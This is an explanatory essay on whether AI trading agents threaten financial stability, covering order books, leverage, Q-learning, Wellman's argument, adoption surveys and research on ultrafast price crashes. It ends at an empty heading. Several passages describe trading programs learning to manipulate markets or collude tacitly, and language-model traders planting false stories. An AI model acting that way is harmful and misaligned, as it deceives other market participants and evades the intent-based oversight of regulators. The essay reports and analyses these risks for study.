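# AI Trading Agents and Financial Stability: The Risks of Markets Faster than Human Reaction

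## Markets, trading algorithms and the argument that finance is an AI safety problem

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, put its share of US stock trading at more than half. High-frequency trading is the fastest kind. Its programs depend on reacting within milliseconds or microseconds, and they hold what they buy only briefly. The broader term "trading agent" covers any program that chooses its own trades to pursue a goal, whether it follows fixed rules, learns by trial and error or runs on a language model.

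Financial stability is a property of the whole system rather than of any one firm. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for it and aims for a system able to "absorb rather than amplify shocks" (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). The worry is that trading agents amplify shocks. Many programs, each doing roughly what its owner wants, might together produce price falls or inflated profits that no owner intended. Whether they can depends a good deal on how the market matches orders.

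### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a given amount at a stated price or better. If nobody accepts that price, the order waits in the book until somebody does or its owner cancels it. A market order trades at once, at the best prices waiting in the book. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller accepts, and the spread is the gap between them.

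Gould and colleagues give an example in which buyers are waiting for two lots (a lot is the smallest amount anyone can trade) at $1.50, one lot at $1.49 and more at $1.48. The lowest asking price is $1.53, so the spread is 3 cents. If a new buyer offers $1.48, the order joins the queue there and no price changes. An offer of $1.51 would instead set a new bid and narrow the spread to 2 cents.

If a trader sells four lots at once into the original book, two go at $1.50, one at $1.49 and the last at $1.48, for an average of $1.4925. The bid drops to $1.48 and the spread widens to 5 cents. The price falls because the order is bigger than the queue at the best price, not because anyone has learned anything about what the asset is worth.

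The size of such a fall depends on how many orders are waiting. According to *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction*, the denser the book, the less a market order moves the price. If forty lots were waiting at $1.50 instead of two, the same sale would not move the bid. If only two were waiting there and the next buyer was at $1.30, the sale would push the bid down by 13 percent. Traders call the first book deep and the second thin. Liquidity is how much they can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. Gould and colleagues, citing the economist Albert Kyle, add that a liquid market also recovers quickly after a random shock, which matters for crashes that reverse within minutes.

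Pension funds and other large institutions usually place orders that exceed what is available near the current price, and other traders who spot a half-finished order change their quotes to profit from it. The price then rises as the institution buys and falls as it sells, which market participants call slippage (London Review of Books, *How to make money in microseconds*).

Much of the liquidity in a book comes from market makers, traders who keep offers to buy and sell in the book at the same time. They earn the spread but risk getting stuck with a holding they don't want, or trading with somebody who knows more than they do. Exchanges let traders cancel waiting orders, as *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) points out, so market makers can withdraw this liquidity and leave a deep book thin without a single trade.

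Leverage, which means borrowing to buy more than one's own funds allow, makes price falls worse. A fund that puts up $10 and borrows $90 holds $100 of shares. If the shares lose 5 percent, the fund has $95 of shares, $90 of debt and only $5 of its own. The lender may then make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, and a fund without spare cash has to sell shares. To get back to its original ratio of ten to one, it must sell $45 of shares, nearly half of what it holds. When many funds do this in a market with few buy orders, the price drops again and more margin calls follow.

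The Bank of England found in July 2026 that leverage in equity markets had risen significantly (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report*, 2026). That November it judged that hedge funds had amplified the swings in AI companies' shares by cutting their borrowing, with little effect on other markets (World Journal, *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, in Chinese).

### Three kinds of trading agent

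The oldest kind of trading algorithm follows fixed rules. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes traditional algorithmic trading as rigid protocols that people define and hard-code. For example, an execution algorithm feeds a large order into the market in small pieces to limit slippage. A simple arbitrage program buys a share for $30 in one market, sells it for $32 in another and keeps the $2 difference. People can read the rules of each program, but those rules don't specify how a hundred such programs will affect one another.

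A reinforcement learner gets its behaviour from results. Its designers specify what it can observe, what it can do and what counts as a reward, usually profit, and the program finds out by trial and error which actions pay. Q-learning is the simplest version and the one that economists use most readily in experiments, because its workings are easy to inspect. The program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action *a* in each situation *s*. The number estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the program revises one entry. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) gives the rule, here in slightly simplified notation:

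new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the program's new situation, and the last term is the highest estimate for any action *a′* available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The learning rate α sets how far one result shifts the estimate. At 0 the program learns nothing, and at 1 the newest result completely replaces the old estimate.

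Suppose the entry for "buy after a price fall" is 10. The program buys after a fall, makes a profit of 4, and reaches a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 12. With γ at 0.95, the new estimate from this step is 4 + 0.95 × 12 = 15.4. With α at 0.1, this raises the entry slightly, to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 15.4 = 10.54. Dou and colleagues set α at 0.01 for their simulated traders, which would have raised the entry only to 10.054.

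Only the profit enters the sum. Whether it came from a good forecast or from misleading other traders makes no difference to the entry.

Most of the time the program takes the action with the highest estimate. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) describes the exploration rate, which is the probability that the program instead picks an action at random. Without these random choices, the program might settle on the first action that worked and never find a better one.

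Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning arrives at the correct values, given suitable learning and exploration rates, when the environment follows fixed probabilities that depend only on the current situation and action. A market full of other learners doesn't meet that condition, because the most profitable action for one program depends on what the others do, and they are changing too. Dou and colleagues note that no general proof of convergence exists for the market they model. They ran simulations instead, and their traders took between about 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle. These traders observed only the previous period's prices and asset values, plus the current asset value. Programs that observe more usually need a neural network instead of a table of learned values, and a neural network has no entries to look up.

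Language-model agents are the newest kind of trading algorithm. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes a loop that many of them run, in which they take in market information, store past experience, reason about a decision, trade, and learn from the outcome. Unlike older machine-learning models, they produce written reasons for their trades, but keeping those reasons faithful to what the system did takes extra engineering.

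The bigger change may be in the information AI agents can trade on. Wellman (2023), in *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, argued that AI did well in trading early partly because the interface is simple, consisting of streams of buy and sell orders. Language models let trading systems use huge bodies of human writing as well. They can also write, so a trading system can question people for information or plant false stories.

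The kinds overlap. FLAG-Trader, for example, which *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) cites, combines a language model with reinforcement learning.

### Wellman's argument

Michael Wellman is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who has worked on AI and economics for decades. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, backed his project on AI threats to the financial system with a grant of $200,000. The money came from a programme that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for. Across the project summary, the 2016 profile and a talk he gave that June, his case comes to five premises:

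1. Finance is at the leading edge of autonomous decision-making by machines.
2. Finance is critical to the economy and also fragile, because its crises are "information events".
3. Trading programs interact at speeds beyond human reaction, with effects on market stability that are poorly understood.
4. Existing oversight cannot keep up.
5. Lessons from dealing with these near-term agents may carry over to far more capable ones.

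The first claim is mostly historical and can be tested against the record of how trading became automated. In 2023 Wellman made it more specific, telling the Senate that algorithmic trading was the first widespread use of autonomous agents in a high-stakes domain. He also conceded that nobody outside the trading firms can measure how much AI they use, because they keep almost everything about their methods secret. He inferred from hiring, technology spending and market observations that its use is pervasive.

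A financial crisis is an information event because, unlike an earthquake, it can begin without physical damage, when people change their minds about what assets are worth or who will be able to pay their debts. The consequences are still real, and the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System* points to the trillions of dollars of output that the world lost after 2008. One way trading programs could contribute is by mistaking a price drop caused by a thin order book for one caused by bad news, since the two look much alike to a program that reads only prices. Research on simultaneous selling and bank runs tests this second premise, because in both, one participant's fear gives the next a reason to act.

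The third premise is partly a claim about what we don't yet know, so better research could make it out of date. In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, Wellman (2016) listed three ways algorithms differ from human traders: they respond faster and more precisely, they apply their models to circumstances nobody may have anticipated, and their owners can copy them across securities and exchanges worldwide. Evidence on reaction speed and on crashes bears on this premise, including the flash crash of May 2010 and Knight Capital's loss of $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Learned manipulation and tacit collusion are also relevant, but their unintended effects come from learning and could arise in a slow market too.

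Wellman's project set out to reduce that ignorance with simulated markets. The results of such simulations depend on how the researcher tells the traders to behave, which is a well-known weakness. His group therefore gave its simulated traders a range of strategies and looked for stable combinations, in which no trader would gain by switching. In his 2023 testimony, he reported that algorithmic market makers can help investors when the market is thin and the market makers compete, but can take money from investors in busy markets.

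Premise 4 has a technical part and a legal part. Wellman told Kumar that market regulators are "really outgunned as far as the technology goes" and lack the expertise and infrastructure to follow the industry. The legal part, called the "AI loophole", came later. Laws generally assume that people make the decisions, and much of the law on manipulation depends on intent, so it is unclear how that law applies to a program that learned manipulation by itself. Three later subjects test the premise: agents that people cannot interpret, liability for a machine's trades, and controls fast enough to work without waiting for a person.

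The first four premises could all be true and trading agents could still be a matter for financial regulators alone. The fifth would make them relevant to people who worry about AI in general. Wellman hoped that regulating today's agents would teach lessons for use "when the superintelligence comes along". That requires trading agents to share with much more capable systems the properties that make them hard to control. Kumar's candidates are speed, easy copying, independent action and adaptation to the environment. No single body of evidence tests this premise. The work on manipulation, collusion and interpretability comes closest, and the final assessment has to take it into account.

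Central bankers now take up parts of the same argument. In March 2026 a Bank of England committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. A month later the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, saying it was running simulations and working with foreign counterparts to study how agents might affect trading (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In November, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, had warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

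Regulators also worry about fraud, AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the stretched valuations and heavy borrowing of AI companies. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, by Milliken and Seers, led with the last of these in November. Each of these risks could do damage even if people placed every order by hand, so they are separate from Wellman's argument, which concerns the effects of the trading programs themselves.

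## Why financial trading was automated early, and how far AI has got

Wellman's first premise, that finance is at the leading edge of autonomous decision-making, could refer to the share of activity that machines handle, their authority to act without a person's approval, or their speed. A field can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. Email filters sort almost every message without human approval, but a mistake usually does little harm. Online advertising may be the closest rival to trading, since programs bid against one another for space on a web page while the page loads. Wellman's later wording is easier to defend because it limits the claim to high-stakes domains.

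The case for finance is good on all three measures if it is based on fixed-rule programs. It is much weaker if it is based on language-model agents, which firms use widely for office work but rarely for trading.

### Why trading suits machines

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), which market participants run, sets standards for wholesale trading. According to its *AI in Trading* (2026), firms first used technology to replace paper and speed up the back office, then to automate parts of order execution. Many now rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions.

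Trading was easier to automate than work such as nursing or construction, for several reasons. As Wellman noted, the interface is simple. A program can read the order book and send orders without a camera or hands. Profit also gives a single measure of success in money, whereas a doctor may have to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, with no agreed way to compare the two.

Feedback also comes quickly in some kinds of trading. A market maker may trade thousands of times a day and find out within minutes whether its quotes lose money. A pension fund that buys shares to hold for twenty years gets few results to learn from, and luck can hide bad judgement for a long time. This helps explain why machines took over execution and market making sooner than long-term investment.

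Competition then forced slower firms to follow. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $50.02 and good news raises their value to $50.10. If a faster trader buys 1,000 shares before the market maker can cancel the offer, the market maker loses $80. A firm that keeps losing this way has to get faster, charge a wider spread or leave the market. This pressure led to the race for lower latency.

Little of this requires intelligence, because a program with three rules can make money if it applies them before anyone else does. So the early automation of trading is weak evidence that trading will also be the first field in which people hand decisions to more capable AI.

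### What automation did to trading costs

Narrower spreads are the simplest benefit of algorithmic trading to look for, and spreads on US shares did narrow as it became more common. But US exchanges had also switched in 2001 from pricing in sixteenths of a dollar (6.25 cents) to single cents, which allowed narrower spreads whether people or algorithms were trading.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, found a way to isolate the effect of algorithms. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish changes in its best prices automatically, which clerks had until then updated by hand. Fresh prices helped algorithms far more than people. Because the exchange introduced the change for different shares at different times, the economists could compare shares that already had it with shares that did not yet have it.

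Algorithmic trading increased after the change, and spreads on large companies' shares narrowed, mainly because market makers lost less to better-informed traders. Small companies' shares showed no clear effect. For a while, market makers kept more revenue per trade, so investors didn't receive the whole gain at once. The market was calm in 2003, and share prices were generally rising over the wider period. The economists left open whether algorithms would help as much in a turbulent or falling market.

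Large institutional orders also suffer slippage, which the spread doesn't measure. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (Van Kervel and Menkveld, 2019) studied such orders in Swedish shares. High-frequency traders at first supplied liquidity by taking the other side. But when an order reflected good information about the share's value, they eventually switched to trading in the same direction as the institution, competing with it for the remaining shares.

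Brokers now use AI to reduce this cost. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, judged execution the stage of a trade where AI is most promising, according to The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*. Estimating how far an order will move the price is difficult, especially in securities that seldom trade, and a better estimate lets the broker choose a better size and pace for each piece of the order.

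These findings indicate that algorithms made ordinary trading in large companies' shares cheaper in calm markets. Concerns about stability mostly relate to turbulent markets, when the same programs can cancel their quotes.

### How much trading is algorithmic

EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), the term covers any trading in which a computer determines some aspect of an order beyond where to send it or how to process it afterwards. This includes both a ten-line program that splits an order into equal pieces and a neural network that selects what to buy.

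High-frequency trading is a narrower category, but its share is no easier to measure. In a 2014 study of one month's trading in 100 stocks from nine EU countries, ESMA counted it in two ways. Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24 percent of the value traded. When ESMA instead counted any firm that changed or cancelled orders very quickly, including investment banks, the share rose to 43 percent. By number of orders, the two methods gave 58 and 76 percent.

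The US Securities and Exchange Commission noted in 2010 that estimates typically put high-frequency trading at half or more of the trading volume in American shares. Kumar's estimate covers all algorithmic trading, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Wellman's premise depends more on the rough share of trading done by machines than on the exact figure. That share is large in major stock markets, and the machines send individual orders without waiting for approval. People still choose the strategy, set limits on losses and order sizes, and can intervene. Volume figures can't show how many of the programs learn, because a fixed rule and a trained model can send identical orders.

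### Machine learning inside trading systems

Machine learning is usually one part of a larger trading system. FMSB found that its most common use is to supply inputs, such as forecasts of price or trading volume. For example, an execution algorithm may try to match the day's volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all trades, with larger trades counting for more. A machine learning model predicts when trading will be busy, and fixed rules then split the order and send the pieces.

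Some firms also use machine learning to make decisions. A smart order router, a program that chooses which exchange to send an order to, may rely on a learned model. In an illustrative currency-trading system that FMSB describes, reinforcement learning helps decide how to execute trades and adjusts the prices that clients see. Every trade must pass automated checks on price, size and total holdings before it goes out.

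FMSB concluded that none of this amounts to full autonomy, because people supervise the system and can step in. But a supervised system can still trade all day without asking anyone for approval. A person who can only stop a program has much less control over each trade than one who must approve it, and nobody can approve each trade at high speed. FMSB drew its observations from discussions with its own members, who have an interest in persuading regulators that existing controls are adequate. Its account of how the systems work is useful evidence, but its claim that supervision is adequate needs to be tested separately.

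ESMA's evidence seems to conflict. In guidance issued in February 2026, ESMA (2026) referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading. A week later, ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) presented a survey in which firms reported 836 uses of AI. Only 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading, together less than 2 percent of the total. Firms mostly used AI to draft text, process data and write code.

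Several things could explain the gap. The survey counted uses, so a model that prices millions of trades had the same weight as one that translates emails. Traders may not call a statistical method AI if they have used it for years. The sample was also skewed towards small firms and included few responses from some trading centres. There were 184 responses from Portugal and 135 from Malta, but only 8 from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest high-frequency traders are based. The survey is good evidence that AI trading is unusual among ordinary European investment firms, but we can learn little from it about the specialists who do much of the trading.

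In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund reported that the share of patent applications related to algorithmic trading that featured AI had risen from 19 percent in 2017 to more than half each year from 2020. The applications show what companies hoped to build or protect, but many of those ideas may never have reached a market.

### Language-model agents in the office and in the market

Surveys of agentic AI can make it seem to do more trading than it does. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52 percent of 352 finance firms had adopted agentic AI, defined as systems that receive a goal, divide it into tasks, use tools such as databases and change their approach as results come in. This included 29 percent of firms that were running pilots and 23 percent that had more advanced uses. Cambridge Judge Business School's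 *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the whole 52 percent as "experimenting".

That total includes firms piloting agents that answer customers' questions. For trading and portfolio analysis, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that about 40 percent of financial technology firms and 42 percent of traditional institutions were at least piloting some kind of AI. This AI need not be agentic and may only produce analysis for a person to read. Adoption was further ahead in software development, where about three quarters of firms were using or piloting AI.

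The Cambridge respondents volunteered and assessed their own progress. More than half were financial technology firms, and more than a third had few employees. The researchers warned that firms keen on AI were probably more likely to answer, so the 52 percent figure may be too high for finance as a whole.

Most financial firms in a British survey had deployed AI agents, but few gave them much autonomy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published the survey, their fourth on AI, in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reported that 80 percent of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, gave agents a high degree of autonomy, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*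 (2026). Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year.

凤凰网 also named JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among institutions that don't let AI make trading decisions by itself. Automated processes already make most trading decisions at many firms, so these policies presumably restrict newer AI but not conventional algorithms.

The Bank's own statements are consistent with this. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in April that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In June, she said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research, though "that could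 change quickly".

Her June statement relied on FMSB's review, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The later British survey drew on a different set of answers, which makes it better support for her claim. In ESMA's survey, which also supports her claim, agents made up 17 percent of the recorded uses, and firms said about a tenth of those agents worked with no person in the loop.

### What happened when language models traded

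A few public tests have let language models trade without human approval, which large banks do not allow. In October 2025 the AI company Nof1 ran one such contest, Alpha Arena, giving six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. All six received the same instructions and market data, and each decided every few minutes whether to buy, sell or hold.

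Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished about 22 percent ahead, and a DeepSeek model gained about 5 percent. The other four, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, lost from roughly 30 to just over 60 percent. One short contest in a volatile market can't separate skill from luck, especially when the models trade with borrowed money. The contest does show that a small company can put a language model in charge of a real trading account, whatever policy the large banks adopt.

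In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran a longer test, in which 21 language models managed simulated portfolios for 50 days using live prices from US shares and from Polymarket, a market for bets on future events. Models that ranked highly on a general chatbot leaderboard didn't reliably trade better, which is some evidence that a more capable chatbot isn't automatically a better trader. Newer models have since replaced those in both tests.

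Neither test can show how language-model traders affect a market. The Alpha Arena accounts were too small to move major cryptocurrencies much, and simulated orders don't move prices. Their effect on financial stability depends on what happens when such agents control enough money to change the prices other agents see.

### Can one agent be both fast and intelligent?

The most capable models are much slower than the fastest trading programs, which are simple. If no agent is both fast and capable, fears of an intelligent machine that trades faster than people can react may be premature. FMSB's currency example supports this objection. The firm keeps a language model's output several steps away from clients and exchanges because the model takes too long to respond.

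But the same example shows how a system can combine the two. The language model reads news and central bank statements and turns them into a signal of market sentiment. Other models use the signal to forecast prices, and a faster program uses the forecasts to quote and trade. If the language model misreads a statement, the fast program could, within any limits the firm has set, act on the mistake many times before anyone notices.

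Learning also doesn't have to slow a program down when it trades. The simulated traders of Dou and colleagues learned slowly, but a trained Q-learner only has to look up the best action in its table. A small neural network can act quickly too once trained. No program yet appears able to reason broadly about an unfamiliar situation at the speed of high-frequency trading.

The objection therefore applies mainly to the danger of an AI that could devise brilliant strategies in microseconds. It applies less to systems in which slow and fast parts exchange information, and little to tacit collusion, which doesn't depend on speed.

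### What secrecy hides

Trading firms have good reason to hide profitable methods, since a rival who learns of a pattern can trade on it until the profit disappears. *FILS US 2026*, Barnes's trade-press preview of a bond-market conference in Boston, suggested that the public panels might show only the more conservative end of what firms were building. But people preparing for those panels told Barnes that live use of AI in core investment and trading work remained limited, and one said the honest answer was "not yet".

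The surveys could understate AI adoption if firms are secretive, or overstate it if they are enthusiastic. A firm may advertise its customer-service agent but not disclose the model that sets its prices. Regulators can see more than outsiders because EU firms' transaction reports must identify the algorithm responsible for a trade. But the identifier doesn't show whether the algorithm follows fixed rules or learned its strategy, so even a complete record of trades would leave AI adoption uncertain.

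The low figures for autonomous trading are most convincing for large banks and ordinary investment firms, where different kinds of evidence agree. They are least convincing for specialist trading firms, which have the most to hide and the most experience of automation. The figures may also soon be out of date. Two thirds of the AI vendors in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey said their clients went from purchase to deployment within six months, so a firm that had no trading agent when ESMA or Cambridge asked in late 2025 could have one running by the end of 2026.

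## What changes when trading is faster than human reaction

Few people dispute that trading programs interact faster than humans can react. Wellman's third premise, that markets behave differently as a result, is harder to establish, because a fast market might do the same things as a slow one, only more quickly.

### How much fits into a second

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) gives two benchmarks from research on human reactions. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs at least about one second to notice a cue and physically respond. The paper also mentions a chip, new at the time, that prepared a trade in 740 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), nearly 900,000 times faster than the grandmaster's reaction.

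A superhuman timescale is a period too short for a person to notice an event and respond to it, but long enough for programs to do so many times. If each program takes 10 microseconds to respond to the one before it, 100,000 responses fit into one second. People who took one second per response would need almost 28 hours to make as many.

That figure is an upper limit that requires the computers to sit next to each other, since no signal can travel faster than light. Around 2013 the fastest link between New York and Chicago took 8.5 milliseconds for a round trip, so programs in the two cities could answer each other at most about 118 times a second. Most orders also provoke no response. The arithmetic shows how much feedback is possible, but not that any occurs.

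How quickly people can react also depends on the task. One second may be enough to press a button once someone has decided to press it, but working out whether a price is falling because of bad news or a faulty program can take many minutes. A crash like that of May 2010, which developed over about five minutes, can therefore be too fast for people to work out its cause, even though they have ample time to press a button.

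### Johnson's 18,520 events

Neil Johnson, then a physicist at the University of Miami, published a study in *Scientific Reports* in 2013 with co-authors including Eric Hunsader, the founder of the market-data firm Nanex. They searched millisecond price records for many shares on several exchanges, from January 2006 to February 2011, for what researchers now call ultrafast extreme events. In such an event, a share price ticks at least ten times in one direction before ticking back and changes by more than 0.8 percent (40 cents for a $50 share), all in under 1,500 milliseconds.

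They found 18,520 events, or about 14 per trading day across all the shares. One crash lasted 25 milliseconds. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* traces the criterion to a 2010 Nanex blog post and puts the later rate in US shares at about a dozen a day. So the cut-offs of 0.8 percent and 1.5 seconds are a data firm's convention, not derived from a theory of markets or human reactions.

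The claim that markets behave differently below human reaction time is based on the sizes of crashes and upward spikes. Over longer periods, large price moves roughly follow a power law, in which each doubling in size makes a move rarer by the same factor. If moves of 2 percent are an eighth as common as moves of 1 percent, then moves of 4 percent are an eighth as common as moves of 2 percent. Johnson and colleagues found that events longer than a second fitted this pattern well. When they added progressively shorter events, the fit broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. About ten times as many events lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000.

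Johnson and colleagues interpreted the break as the point where people drop out and the market enters an "all-machine phase". They suggested that the break came at a shorter duration for crashes because most traders own shares and respond to a fall as fast as they can. Human reaction times vary so much with the task that a break almost anywhere between half a second and a few seconds could have seemed to match one, so the match with the grandmaster's 650 milliseconds may be a coincidence.

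Their explanation is a model of crowding. Each of N simulated traders watches the last *m* price moves, recorded only as up or down. Each trader has a few strategies for deciding what to do after a given pattern, uses whichever has worked best lately, and stays out of the market if none has done well. The model contains 2^(m+1) different strategies, and what matters is how this number compares with the number of traders:

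η = 2^(m+1) / N

If 160 traders use the last nine moves, there are 1,024 strategies (η = 6.4) and few traders share one. If they use only the last three, there are 16 strategies (η = 0.1) and an average of ten traders share each one. Under the paper's formulas, the typical price fluctuation is about 12 units in the first market and between 23 and 33 in the second, more crowded one. The gap grows with the number of traders, N. Fluctuations grow in proportion to N in a crowded market, but only with the square root of N when traders act independently, because their purchases and sales mostly cancel out.

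Speed matters in the model because faster programs have to be simpler. A program that has to act within microseconds can't process much past information, so *m* is small. There are then few strategies to choose from, and many traders end up using the same ones without meaning to. The model also produces sudden rebounds without news or outside intervention.

The inference from speed to crowding is the weakest part of the argument. The data contained prices but not the traders' identities or strategies, so nobody could check how many programs followed the same rule. Simple programs can still differ in what triggers a trade and how much they trade. Slow traders would also crowd together if they all relied on the same three price moves.

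Johnson and colleagues acknowledged in the 2012 version that other explanations were possible and that ruling them out might require data on who traded. *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), the university's announcement of the 2013 article, was less cautious, attributing the events to ultrafast computer trading and ruling out regulations and mistaken trades as causes. In it, Johnson also compared the algorithms to predators that strike before their prey knows they are there, which describes a different mechanism from an accidental crowd.

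Johnson and colleagues made their boldest claim about the financial crisis of 2008. The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and the researchers compared the events to the tiny cracks that can appear in an aircraft's fuselage before a piece breaks off.

### One large order or many fast ones?

A price can move very quickly without any program reacting to another. If an order book holds buy orders at a dozen prices, each 0.1 percent below the last, a single sell order large enough to fill them all produces a run of trades at falling prices within milliseconds. This run meets Johnson's criterion even if a person sent the sell order and nobody responded to it.

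In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found 5,529 mini flash crashes during 2007 and 2008 in the shares of companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. They included only companies whose shares traded continuously through both years. Their records didn't identify individual orders, so they attributed the largest single jump in the best bid or ask during each event to one market order.

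In 57 percent of crashes and 60 percent of spikes, one jump moved the price by at least 0.5 percent. In 40 percent of crashes and 45 percent of spikes, one jump was big enough to meet the 0.8 percent criterion. The paper's summary is that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 percent of events. This slightly overstates the result, because the average event moved the price by 1.4 to 1.5 percent, and a 0.5 percent jump is only about a third of that.

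Caution is also warranted because a bid can drop when traders cancel their orders, even without a large sale. In addition, the timestamps were accurate only to the second, so Braun and colleagues had to widen the time limit to two seconds and space the trades evenly within each second. They knew the sequence of trades but not how quickly one followed another, and they called for a repeat with millisecond data.

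Even so, the study undermines the inference that an event involved feedback between machines because it was short. It doesn't show that people sent the large orders, since algorithms send them too. It also doesn't rule out feedback in the remaining events, some of which are hard to explain with one order. At 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, the shares of six energy companies had eight crashes between them on several exchanges, all within a second. Somebody may have sold a basket of energy shares at once, or programs may have spread the fall from one share to the next. About 9 percent of the seconds with an event had more than one.

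Braun and colleagues also followed the next 100 trades. About a quarter of the events had almost fully reversed after a single trade, as one would expect if someone quickly filled a brief gap in the order book. But fewer than 40 percent recovered completely, and about 30 percent regained less than a fifth of the move. Flash crashes largely reverse, so many ultrafast crashes are not flash crashes. In a busy share, though, 100 trades can pass in seconds, so we can't tell from these figures where the price stood an hour later.

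The crisis itself may be a simpler explanation for why banks' shares had so many events. In the same data, financial companies averaged 33 each, compared with 3 for makers and sellers of everyday consumer goods, and the number of events surged in September and October 2008, when the crisis was already under way. Goldman Sachs had 124 events that year and Apple had nine. When Braun and colleagues compared typical snapshots of the two order books, Goldman's had many empty price levels while Apple's was densely filled. A crisis that makes large orders more common and order books thinner would produce the pattern that Johnson found. A fixed threshold of 0.8 percent is also easier to reach when prices are swinging widely. The crisis seems much more likely to have caused the events than the reverse. Johnson and colleagues offered an analogy for the reverse but did not explain how a 25-millisecond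 dip could lead to a bank's failure.

### Later evidence on thin markets and fast traders

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group as Braun, uses better data. It covers 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years, with timestamps in milliseconds for 2014 and nanoseconds for 2021. With the original limit of 1.5 seconds, it counts 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The rise is weak evidence of a trend because 492 of the 2021 events happened on a single day, 28 January. Of those, 444 were in American Airlines, during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet on falling prices had to buy shares as prices rose.

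Single large jumps in the best quotes were again common. Jumps tended to be bigger when fewer shares had traded, and the bid-ask spread was, on average, already widening before an event began. Most events came soon after the market's official opening or closing time, when the order book often has gaps. So the "large" orders in Braun's study need not have been for many shares, only for many relative to what was waiting in the book.

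Henrichs and colleagues concluded that the mix of people and machines doesn't matter much. Algorithms took over most of the remaining human trading between 2007 and 2021, yet the events kept a similar form. This is good evidence against a separate all-machine phase with its own laws, but weaker evidence that machines weren't responsible for the events, because the researchers had neither the full order book nor the traders' identities. If fast market makers had just cancelled their orders, the thin order book was itself a result of how trading programs behave.

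Studies that can distinguish between types of trader suggest that the fastest traders can worsen sudden price moves, but don't show that they start them. In British shares between January 2014 and June 2015, the FCA found that "hybrid" firms appeared to drive sudden price moves by trading aggressively in the same direction. These firms mainly trade for clients, though they may use technology like that of high-frequency traders. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, studied the fastest and most extreme moves. They found no evidence that high-frequency traders set these moves off, but found that those traders made them worse by adding to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. They also warned that the answer depends on how researchers choose which price moves to include.

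*High-frequency trading during flash crashes* finds that high-frequency traders took liquidity out of the market when it was scarcest, even when the exchange was rewarding them for supplying it. Slower traders bought at the reduced price instead. If that is typical, even a market full of fast programs depends on slower participants to end a fall, and they cannot help stop one that is over before they can act.

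### The race to be first

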